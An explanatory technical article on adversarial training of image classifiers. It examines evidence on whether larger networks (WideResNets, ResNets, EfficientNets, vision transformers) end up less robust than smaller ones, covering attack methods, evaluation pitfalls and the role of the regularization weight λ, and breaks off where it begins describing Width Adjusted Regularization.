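# Why larger image classifiers can lose more adversarial robustness than smaller ones after adversarial training

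## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and gives a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel it, with changes so small that a person would notice little or no difference. Adversarial training is the defence that has best withstood later attacks. At every step, an attack algorithm alters the training pictures, and the network learns to label the altered versions correctly.

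*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training its present form and found that it needs large networks. When trained against a strong attack, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, and the loss under attack fell as the networks were enlarged. Most later work also finds that size helps. But *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) and *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) both report larger networks that were less robust than smaller ones after adversarial training.

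### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, each stored as an integer brightness level from 0 to 255.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each of the image's 3,072 numbers by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the brightness range. The change can differ from one number to the next. This limit is a bound in the ℓ∞ norm, and some papers write it as 0.031 or 8. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, 4/255 is common.

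Much smaller changes can fool an ordinary network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, with a budget of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. They explain the effect using a unit that computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε*mn*. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, the change is about 96*m*, because thousands of tiny changes all push the sum the same way. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects mostly cancel.

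### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

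Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and *L* for the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Plain adversarial training minimizes this objective alone.

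Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction. This would be the best attack if the loss were linear in the input, but in a deep network the loss curves, so one long step can miss the worst point. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best attack.

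Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2 levels each. Without the projection, those steps could change a pixel value by 14 levels, more than the permitted 8.

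Each step of plain adversarial training begins with a batch of pictures, often 128. While the network's weights are held fixed, PGD starts from a random point within the budget around each picture and produces an attacked version. The network classifies the attacked pictures, and the trainer computes the cross-entropy against the original labels and updates the weights to lower this loss. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the weights have changed.

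The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so this procedure might not lower the min-max objective. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction of descent, but its conditions do not strictly hold here because common network units have kinks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues therefore also rely on experiments. They started PGD 100,000 times from random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a few steps usually get close to the highest loss that gradient methods can find. They also found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

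Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training because each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Using FGSM instead saves most of that time but can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

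### Splitting the loss: λ and TRADES

The share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly is its clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly to begin with and no permitted change alters the label. (The share of pictures that meet the second condition, whether the label is right or wrong, is the perturbation stability.)

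Wu and colleagues write the training loss so that these two requirements appear separately:

$$L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\lambda\cdot\max_{\hat{x}}\big[L(\theta,\hat{x},y)-L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The first term is the loss on the clean picture. The bracket is the extra loss that the best permitted attack *x̂* adds, and the regularization weight λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 1 the two clean losses cancel, leaving *L*(θ, *x̂*, *y*), which is plain adversarial training. With λ = 0.5 the formula is an equal mix of clean and attacked loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. Nothing in the formula makes λ = 1 the best setting for networks of every size.

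TRADES, the most widely used variant, changes the second term. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that errors under attack are of two kinds: pictures that the network gets wrong anyway, and pictures that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. Their loss has a term for each:

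$$L\big(f(x),y\big)\;+\;\lambda\cdot\max_{\hat{x}}\,D\big(f(x),f(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's list of probabilities for the clean image, *f*(*x̂*) is the list for the attacked one, and *D* measures the difference between them, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term does not include the correct label *y*, so it is zero whenever the network gives the same probabilities before and after the attack, even if its answer is wrong. Only the first term penalizes the wrong answer.

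The attack used in training also changes. It now searches for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from the prediction on the clean image. At the clean image, this distance and its gradient are both zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, while Wu and colleagues write it as λ. The following sections use the latter notation, so Zhang and colleagues' 1/λ = 6 becomes λ = 6. The same λ also means different things in TRADES and plain adversarial training, because their second terms differ. A typical value is 6 for TRADES and 1 for plain adversarial training.

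The choice of λ strongly affects both robust and clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with weights from 0.1 to 5. Robust accuracy against 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. A comparison between a large and a small network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the λ used for each.

### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

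Measuring true robust accuracy would require checking every permitted change to every test image. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower.

Huang and colleagues report results for one large network after plain adversarial training, with the budget at 8/255 throughout. The same network classified 64.1% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under FGSM, 49.9% under 20-step PGD and 46.1% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

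Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced failures of PGD to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which someone has to choose and suits some networks better than others. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predicted labels, so a network can look robust merely because its scores are large.

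Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it whenever progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to the picture and keeps those that help, without using gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

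Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published networks. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, but another CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.5%, which made it the less robust of the two. The clearest case of vanishing gradients was a network with 81.3% clean accuracy, which kept 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack alone but only 40.2% under the full set.

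AutoAttack has since become the standard way to measure robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). However, many papers on network size still rely mainly on 20-step PGD, and they often report differences of only one or two points between large and small networks. PGD and AutoAttack results for a single network differ by more than that, so a small difference under PGD alone is weak evidence.

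Robust accuracy also depends on when in training it is measured. On test images, it often peaks during training and then declines (robust overfitting), so papers report it for either the best saved version of a network or the last one. Huang and colleagues' large network had a robust accuracy of 49.2% under AutoAttack at its best point and 46.1% at the end of training.

### What "larger" can mean

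A network can be larger in several ways. Depth is the number of layers in sequence. Width is the number of channels in each layer, where a channel is a grid of numbers that records where in the image some pattern occurs. The parameter count is the total number of trainable weights, and computation per image is the number of arithmetic operations needed to classify one image. Two networks with the same parameter count can differ in depth, width and computation per image.

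Most of the experiments use WideResNets, a family of networks designed so that depth and width could vary separately (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016, *Wide Residual Networks*). The networks are named by depth and width, so WRN-34-10 has 34 convolutional layers and is 10 times as wide as the original thin version. Each block is a pair of convolutions whose output is added to the block's input, and the blocks are arranged in three stages. WRN-34-10 has five blocks per stage, which account for 30 of its convolutions, and the other four are outside the blocks. From each stage to the next, the grid halves in height and width and the number of channels doubles.

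Parameters and computation grow in proportion to depth and to the square of width. At depth 40, widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters, so each doubling of width roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

The two quantities are spread very differently over the stages, as the arithmetic for a typical convolution in WRN-34-10 makes plain:

| Stage | Grid | Channels | Weights per convolution | Multiplications per image |
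|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 32 × 32 | 160 | 0.23 million | 236 million |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 320 | 0.92 million | 236 million |
| 3 (nearest the output) | 8 × 8 | 640 | 3.69 million | 236 million |

The last stage holds about three quarters of the network's 46 million parameters but does only about a third of the computation. An extra block in the first stage barely changes the parameter count but adds as much computation as an extra block in the last stage. Wu and colleagues widened all three stages together, while Huang and colleagues changed the depth and width of each stage separately, so "larger" means different things in the two papers.

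Some recent experiments use vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, and its self-attention layers let each patch use information from every other patch. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard versions, which have 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. Smaller patches make the sequence longer, which increases the computation per image.

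## What experiments show about size and robustness

Shen (2024), in *The investigation of robustness differences for variously-sized models in adversarial attacks*, makes one of the plainest claims that larger networks do worse. Shen attacked three convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet) and a vision transformer, all well-known classifiers, and used plain adversarial training as the defence. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM, essentially PGD without the random start) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a wrong label outscore the correct one.

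After adversarial training, Shen observed "a notable decrease" in the robustness of the larger models compared with the smaller ones. Shen suggests this is likely because the larger model extracts features differently and trains less efficiently. Shen recommends smaller models, perhaps improved by knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The abstract doesn't give accuracies or name the dataset or the version of the vision transformer, so readers can't tell from it how large the decrease was.

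It is also unclear which of the four networks count as large. In their standard ImageNet versions, VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, ResNet-18 about 12 million and GoogLeNet about 7 million. About 124 million of VGG16's parameters are in its three final fully connected layers, which CIFAR-10 versions usually replace with one small layer, leaving about 15 million in total. Vision transformers range from about 6 million parameters to more than 600 million, with 86 million in the base version, so Shen's could be the smallest or the largest of the four.

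Even with a clear order of size, the four designs differ in many other ways, including depth, layer type and how well a given training recipe suits them. Comparisons within one family avoid most of this problem. For example, Wu and colleagues compared WideResNets and found that wider networks were less stable under attack.

### Ways of measuring the loss

"Losing more robustness" can mean several things, and they can point in opposite directions. The table compares two invented networks.

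| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 80% | 88% |
| Robust accuracy before adversarial training | 2% | 10% |
| Robust accuracy after adversarial training | 48% | 50% |
| Gap between clean and robust accuracy | 32 points | 38 points |
| Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy | 60% | 57% |
| Gain in robust accuracy from the defence | 46 points | 40 points |

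The large network is the more robust of the two, but the attack lowers its accuracy by more points, it keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy, and it gained less from adversarial training. In all three comparisons, its other strengths make it look worse. Its accuracy falls further partly because it had more correct answers to lose, and it gained less partly because it started higher.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy can be misleading, and so can their ratio. A CIFAR-10 network that gives every image the same label has 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy, so its gap is zero and its ratio is 100%, but it is useless. The smallest networks trained by Mądry and colleagues ended up giving every image the same label.

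Adversarial training can also make one network lose more clean accuracy than another. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related design. The adversarially trained classifiers had lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy. The average loss for 30 ImageNet classifiers was 8.5 points.

Shen's "notable decrease" could refer to any of these measures. Robust accuracy is the relevant one for choosing a network that has to withstand attacks, so the advice to use smaller models follows only if the larger ones had lower robust accuracy. The other measures are more useful for studying how the defence works.

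### Earlier results in favour of size

In the first experiments with adversarial training on ImageNet, larger networks were more robust. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on batches of 16 clean and 16 attacked images. Their attack took a single step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. Adding two blocks of layers raised accuracy under this attack from 73.5% to 75.4% at a perturbation size of 2/255, and from 73.9% to 74.4% at 16/255. The deeper network also lost slightly less clean accuracy to adversarial training (0.6 points against 0.8).

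They then varied only the width, multiplying the number of filters in every convolution by factors between 0.5 and 2, and measured the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy. With ordinary training, the ratio was best at an intermediate width. With adversarial training, the ratio for one-step attacks kept rising with width and came close to 1 at double width. The ratio for multi-step attacks also tended to rise, with some exceptions.

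However, this training gave almost no protection against stronger attacks. At 8/255, a multi-step version of the same attack cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained Inception v3 to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinarily trained one. The experiment mainly shows that larger networks get better at resisting the weak attack they trained on.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks but gained nothing from it, and suspected that much larger networks might be needed. A year later, Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on smaller datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they began with a tiny network, with two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Some small networks learned to predict only a single label when trained against PGD, a multi-step attack, though they could learn to classify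 clean digits accurately in ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A simple boundary may be enough to separate the training pictures of two classes, but a robust classifier must also keep the whole box of permitted changes around each picture on the correct side, which can take a much more complicated boundary. A network too small to represent that boundary has to give up accuracy on clean pictures to achieve any robustness. This explains why a network can be too small, but it does not imply that enlarging a network that is already big enough will help. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only two widths, a standard ResNet and a version ten times as wide.

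In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained much deeper ResNets on ImageNet, using only attacked images and a budget of 16/255. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, but raised the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by only 0.5 points. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, whereas extra depth barely helped ordinary training beyond 200. The adversarially trained 638-layer network also classified 68.7% of clean images correctly, 6.1 points more than the 152-layer one. Xie and Yuille conclude that even very deep networks underfit attacked images, meaning they are too small to learn them well.

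The absolute accuracies look high for such a large budget, with the basic 152-layer network keeping 39.2%. They are high because the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, drawn at random from the thousand classes, which is much harder than causing any error. Every network faced the same attack, so the comparison between depths is still informative.

Xie and Yuille also found that the training recipe, rather than a lack of capacity, could explain the earlier failure with multi-step attacks. When they mixed clean images into the training batches, as Kurakin and colleagues had done, the robust accuracy of the 152-layer network fell from 39.2% to 20.9%. They attribute the drop to batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over the batch. Clean and attacked images have different averages, so one set of statistics fits neither well. Using separate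 statistics for the two kinds of image brought robust accuracy back to 38.3%.

Very large networks still rank highest for robustness. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the survey by Bunzel is based on WRN-94-16 and reaches 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The top-ranked networks differ from the others in more than size, so this shows only that a very large network can be highly robust.

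### Small networks that gained more

Alparslan and Kim (2021) recommend small networks in *ATRAS*, as Shen does. They trained 40 network designs, with one to eight hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 and again on MNIST. They used FGSM for both training and testing because PGD took too long on their computer. They measured how much the defence raised accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 they report an average gain of 35.2 points for networks with one hidden layer, 31.3 for those with three and 7.3 for anything larger.

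Their full results do not support the conclusion that small networks benefit more. Seven of the eight CIFAR-10 networks with five or more hidden layers scored about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes, on both clean and attacked images, before and after the defence. These networks had learned nothing even in ordinary training, which mostly explains the low average gain for large networks. The eighth gained 36.4 points, more than the average for one-layer networks.

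One of the eight three-layer networks failed in the same way. The other seven gained 35.9 points on average, again slightly more than the one-layer networks. One of those seven had the highest accuracy under attack after the defence, 56.1%. The paper's text also reports an average decrease of 44.5% for two-layer networks, but in its table all 18 gained between 30 and 36 points. Size made little difference to the gain among the networks that trained at all.

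### Many sizes under one protocol

Two recent collections of ImageNet classifiers allow cleaner comparisons. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 networks to study how well attacks on one network carry over to others, and published the robustness of each. They used "free" adversarial training, which repeats every batch (four times here) and saves time by using each backward pass to update both the attack and the weights. They trained with a budget of 2/255 and tested on 50,000 images with 20-step PGD. The table gives the results for four families at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

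| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 60.6% | 31.5% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.4 | 62.2% | 33.0% | 14.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 64.7% | 34.8% | 13.6% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.5 | 68.1% | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 | 68.6% | 40.8% | 18.5% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 21.6 | 68.1% | 39.8% | 17.9% |
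| EfficientNetV2-M | 54.4 | 67.4% | 40.2% | 18.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 119.0 | 66.5% | 37.7% | 17.0% |
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 5.7 | 59.9% | 26.0% | 7.5% |
| ViT-Small/16 | 22.1 | 67.8% | 36.0% | 13.2% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 86.6 | 68.3% | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 304.3 | 72.4% | 36.6% | 12.6% |

Within a family, larger networks are usually more robust, but the gains shrink with size, and there are two clear exceptions. One is EfficientNetV2-L, which is less robust than the two smaller networks in its family. It also has the lowest clean accuracy of the three, so its training may have gone poorly overall. Awad and colleagues used the loss on clean images to decide when to stop training their convolutional networks, which may not have been the best stopping point for robustness.

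Real results for ViT-Large show the same pattern as the invented example. At the training budget, it is very slightly more robust than ViT-Base, but its clean accuracy is 4 points higher, so the gap between its clean and robust accuracy is wider (35.7 points against 31.9). At 3/255, 4/255 and 5/255, it is less robust than both ViT-Base and ViT-Small, which has about a fourteenth of its parameters. Other experiments with transformers trained on attacks that take little compute have produced similar reversals.

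These exceptions come from one trained network of each size, tested only with PGD. With 50,000 test images, sampling error is about 0.2 points, but a second training run could shift the results by more than that. Comparisons between the transformers and the convolutional networks are even less reliable because the two groups had different optimizers and training lengths.

The second collection, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), gives AutoAttack results for 21 published ImageNet classifiers, all tested on the same 1,000 images with a budget of 4/255. It includes one research group's four versions of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. As their size increases from 29 to 50, 89 and 198 million parameters, robust accuracy rises from 50.1% to 53.6%, 58.5% and 60.5%. The gap between clean and robust accuracy also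 narrows with size, from 23 points to 18. In each of the other families from a single group, the larger network is also more robust.

Size predicts robustness much less well when the training recipes differ. The list contains three versions of Swin-B, a transformer with 88 million parameters, from three different groups. They reach 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%, a range of 19 points. A vision transformer with only 23 million parameters reaches 49.5%, more than 10 points above the weakest Swin-B. A comparison of a few networks from different families, such as Shen's, could therefore find that size helps or that it hurts, depending on which networks are chosen and how well the recipe suits each.

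Some evidence that larger networks are more robust comes from tests that are not comparable with these. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But those attacks, such as random noise, geometric masks and image corruptions, were not optimized against the network's gradients, so resistance to them is weak evidence of resistance to the worst change within a perturbation budget.

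### How a weak attack can reverse a ranking

A weak attack can overstate robustness more for one network than for another. Suppose the robust accuracies of the two invented networks, 48% for the small one and 50% for the large one, came from a weak attack. A stronger attack might fool the small network on another 2% of the images and the large one on another 6%. Their robust accuracies would then be 46% and 44%, making the small network the more robust of the two.

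Among ordinarily trained networks, attacks such as PGD tend to overstate robustness more for larger ones. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, compared simple CIFAR-10 networks of different widths. Under PGD, the widest was 10.1 points more robust than the narrowest, which was a sixteenth as wide. They then fixed two weaknesses in the attack. Because gradients can vanish when predictions are very confident, they aimed the attack at the second most likely label. They also smoothed the kinks in the network's units when computing gradients. The widest network's advantage shrank to 0.4 points, mainly because of the first fix.

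Shrinking a network gave the same result. Lee and Chandrakasan removed more and more weights from a large WideResNet they had trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its accuracy fell by more than 25 points under the original attacks, but by less than 1 point under the repaired attacks, which already fooled the full network almost every time.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, found that adding filters to their networks improved resistance to FGSM and PGD but worsened resistance to the Carlini-Wagner attack. The larger networks had smaller gradients, which hinder attacks that follow the gradient of the ordinary loss, while the Carlini-Wagner attack uses a different loss. It also measures the size of a change by its Euclidean length instead of the largest change to any one value, so the opposite results may not be entirely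 due to the strength of the attacks.

Both studies used ordinary training, but adversarial training removes most of this effect. Lee and Chandrakasan's repairs lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet under PGD only from 65.6% to 64.8%. The bias also favours large networks, so it does not readily explain why Shen found them less robust.

If the training attack is weak, adversarial training can produce a network that only looks robust. Xie and Yuille show this with adversarial logit pairing, a variant that also pulls together the network's scores for the clean and attacked versions of an image. A ResNet-101 trained on 10-step attacks kept 50.2% accuracy under 10-step PGD, slightly more than the 48.8% for a ResNet-152 trained on 30-step attacks. Under 2,000 steps, the ResNet-101 fell to 0.8% and the ResNet-152 only to 23.0%. The difference came from the stronger training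 attack rather than the larger size, because a ResNet-152 trained on 10-step attacks kept only 3.3%.

Using FGSM for both training and testing causes another problem. Its single step depends on the correct label in a predictable way, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. A working attack cannot raise accuracy, but their Inception v3, when trained and tested with FGSM, classified 88.7% of attacked images correctly at 8/255 and only 76.6% of clean ones. Alparslan and Kim's FGSM results show a slight version of the same anomaly, with one of their smallest CIFAR-10 networks scoring 52.6% on attacked images and 52.4% on clean ones.

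Rankings can change even between two strong attacks. In Reznik and colleagues' list, a WideResNet with 69 million parameters is more accurate than a transformer with 26 million under 100-step PGD (48.4% to 46.0%), but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The AutoAttack difference is seven images out of 1,000, so the two are practically tied under that attack. Most pairs in the list rank in the same order under both attacks.

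## Wider networks are more sensitive to small input changes

Wu and colleagues give the most detailed account of how extra width can reduce robustness. They trained WRN-34 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 and found that, at the same regularization weight λ, the predictions of wider networks changed more often under attack. They attribute this to a larger local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the loss changes within the perturbation budget around an image. Their experiments clearly show the drop in stability and that a larger λ can make up for it, but the theory behind their explanation is much weaker.

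### Correct answers and stable answers

The robust pictures are the overlap of the correctly classified pictures and the stable ones:

$$S_{\text{robust}} = S_{\text{correct}} \cap S_{\text{stable}}$$

Clean accuracy is the share of images a network classifies correctly, and perturbation stability is the share whose predicted label stays the same under attack. Extra width can raise the first and lower the second, so robust accuracy, which counts only images that meet both conditions, can rise or fall. An untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and Wu and colleagues found that stability gradually falls as the network learns to tell images apart.

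The table shows their results for plain adversarial training (λ = 1), averaged over three runs and measured with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The last two rows were calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Share of test pictures | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (clean accuracy) | 77.30% | 85.82% | 85.62% |
| Stable (perturbation stability) | 66.48% | 62.23% | 61.62% |
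| Correct and stable (robust accuracy) | 47.99% | 50.87% | 50.12% |
| Correct but unstable | 29.31% | 34.95% | 35.50% |
| Stable but wrong | 18.49% | 11.36% | 11.50% |

Although stability fell by 4.3 points from width 1 to width 5, clean accuracy rose by 8.5 points and robust accuracy rose by 2.9. From width 5 to width 10, clean accuracy stopped improving, stability fell by another 0.6 points, and robust accuracy fell by 0.75.

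Part of the fall in stability is a side effect of better accuracy. Under attack, the width-1 network's answer stayed the same on 81% of the pictures it had misclassified, but on only 62% of those it had classified correctly. This is probably because PGD raises the loss on the correct label, which it can do for a misclassified picture without changing the answer. The width-5 network misclassified fewer pictures, so its stability would have fallen to 64.8% even if it had kept its right and wrong answers at the same rates as the width-1 network. That accounts for about 1.7 points of the 4.3-point fall.

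The 0.75-point gap between widths 5 and 10 rests on three runs of each network, with reported spreads of 0.42 and 0.13 points. If those are standard deviations, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the gap could be due to chance. However, width 5 was also ahead by 0.7 to 1.1 points at λ = 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. In *Does Network Width Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, an earlier version of the paper, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained with batches of 64 images instead of 128 and found width 5 ahead at the same four settings. The order is probably real, at least under PGD, the only attack they report for plain adversarial training.

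### Raising λ for wider networks

Wu and colleagues used their general form of the loss to vary λ in plain adversarial training. When λ is above 1, the clean loss has a negative net weight. With λ = 2, for example, the total is twice the attacked loss, minus the clean loss. Occasionally, mostly early in training, PGD fails and finds a picture with a lower loss than the clean one. In those cases, they set the extra loss from the attack to zero.

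The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for every setting they tried.

| Training | λ | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 47.99% | 50.87% | 50.12% |
| Plain | 1.25 | 49.24% | 53.10% | 51.97% |
| Plain | 1.5 | 49.11% | 54.15% | 53.25% |
| Plain | 1.75 | 48.32% | 54.36% | 53.65% |
| Plain | 2 | 47.44% | 54.10% | 55.78% |
| TRADES | 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
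| TRADES | 9 | 48.01% | 55.34% | 55.29% |
| TRADES | 12 | 47.87% | 55.61% | 55.98% |
| TRADES | 15 | 47.15% | 55.49% | 55.96% |
| TRADES | 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | 56.43% |
| TRADES | 21 | 46.26% | 55.31% | 56.07% |

With plain adversarial training, width 10 overtakes width 5 at λ = 2 (55.78% vs. 54.10%). That was the largest value tested, so the best λ for width 10 may be higher. With TRADES, the best λ is 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. The usual value of 6 came from tuning on a small network, ResNet-18. Moving from 6 to the best value gains 0.2 points at width 1, 1.2 at width 5 and 2.3 at width 10.

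The 55.78% figure is a little odd because the width-10 network gained 2.1 points of robust accuracy between λ = 1.75 and λ = 2, while its clean accuracy and stability each changed by about 0.1 points or less. This is possible if the correctly classified examples and the stable examples came to overlap more, but no other step in the results shows a similar change. In the earlier version, Wu and colleagues also found width 10 ahead at λ = 2, by 54.75% to 53.24%. But the width-5 network reached 54.74% at its own best setting, so the two widths were about equal when λ was tuned for each.

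For TRADES, the evidence that greater width can lower robust accuracy is weak. At λ = 6, width 5 leads width 10 by only 0.27 points under PGD, and Wu and colleagues found that width 10 did better under three other attacks. It scored 54.02% against 53.14% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, 52.68% against 52.13% under FAB, and 57.64% against 56.79% under Square Attack. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. In the earlier version of the paper, width 10 also led under PGD at every λ, by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

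Comparing networks trained with different λ can show whether width itself makes a network less stable. In each pair below, the wider network has a larger λ and does better on all three measures.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Width 5, λ = 1 | 85.82% | 62.23% | 50.87% |
| Plain | Width 10, λ = 1.25 | 86.25% | 62.94% | 51.97% |
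| TRADES | Width 5, λ = 9 | 82.77% | 70.66% | 55.34% |
| TRADES | Width 10, λ = 15 | 82.81% | 70.87% | 55.96% |
| TRADES | Width 5, λ = 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| TRADES | Width 10, λ = 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

Some of these margins are smaller than the variation between runs, but the wider network is clearly no worse. The difference between widths 1 and 5 is much larger. With plain training, the width-5 network at λ = 1.5 is as stable as the width-1 network at λ = 1 (66.7% against 66.5%), and its clean accuracy is 7 points higher.

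The drop is therefore mostly a result of keeping λ fixed. At the same λ, a wider network has higher clean accuracy but less stability, and a larger λ can shift the balance back toward stability without losing the advantage of width. The drop still matters in practice because plain adversarial training fixes λ at 1, and many people use TRADES with λ = 6 regardless of network size.

### Width Adjusted Regularization

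Tuning λ by hand means training a wide network several times. Wu and colleagues propose a cheaper method, Width Adjusted Regularization. It assumes that the best ratio between the clean loss and the stability term (before multiplying by λ) is about the same at every width, even though the best λ is not. The method works as follows:

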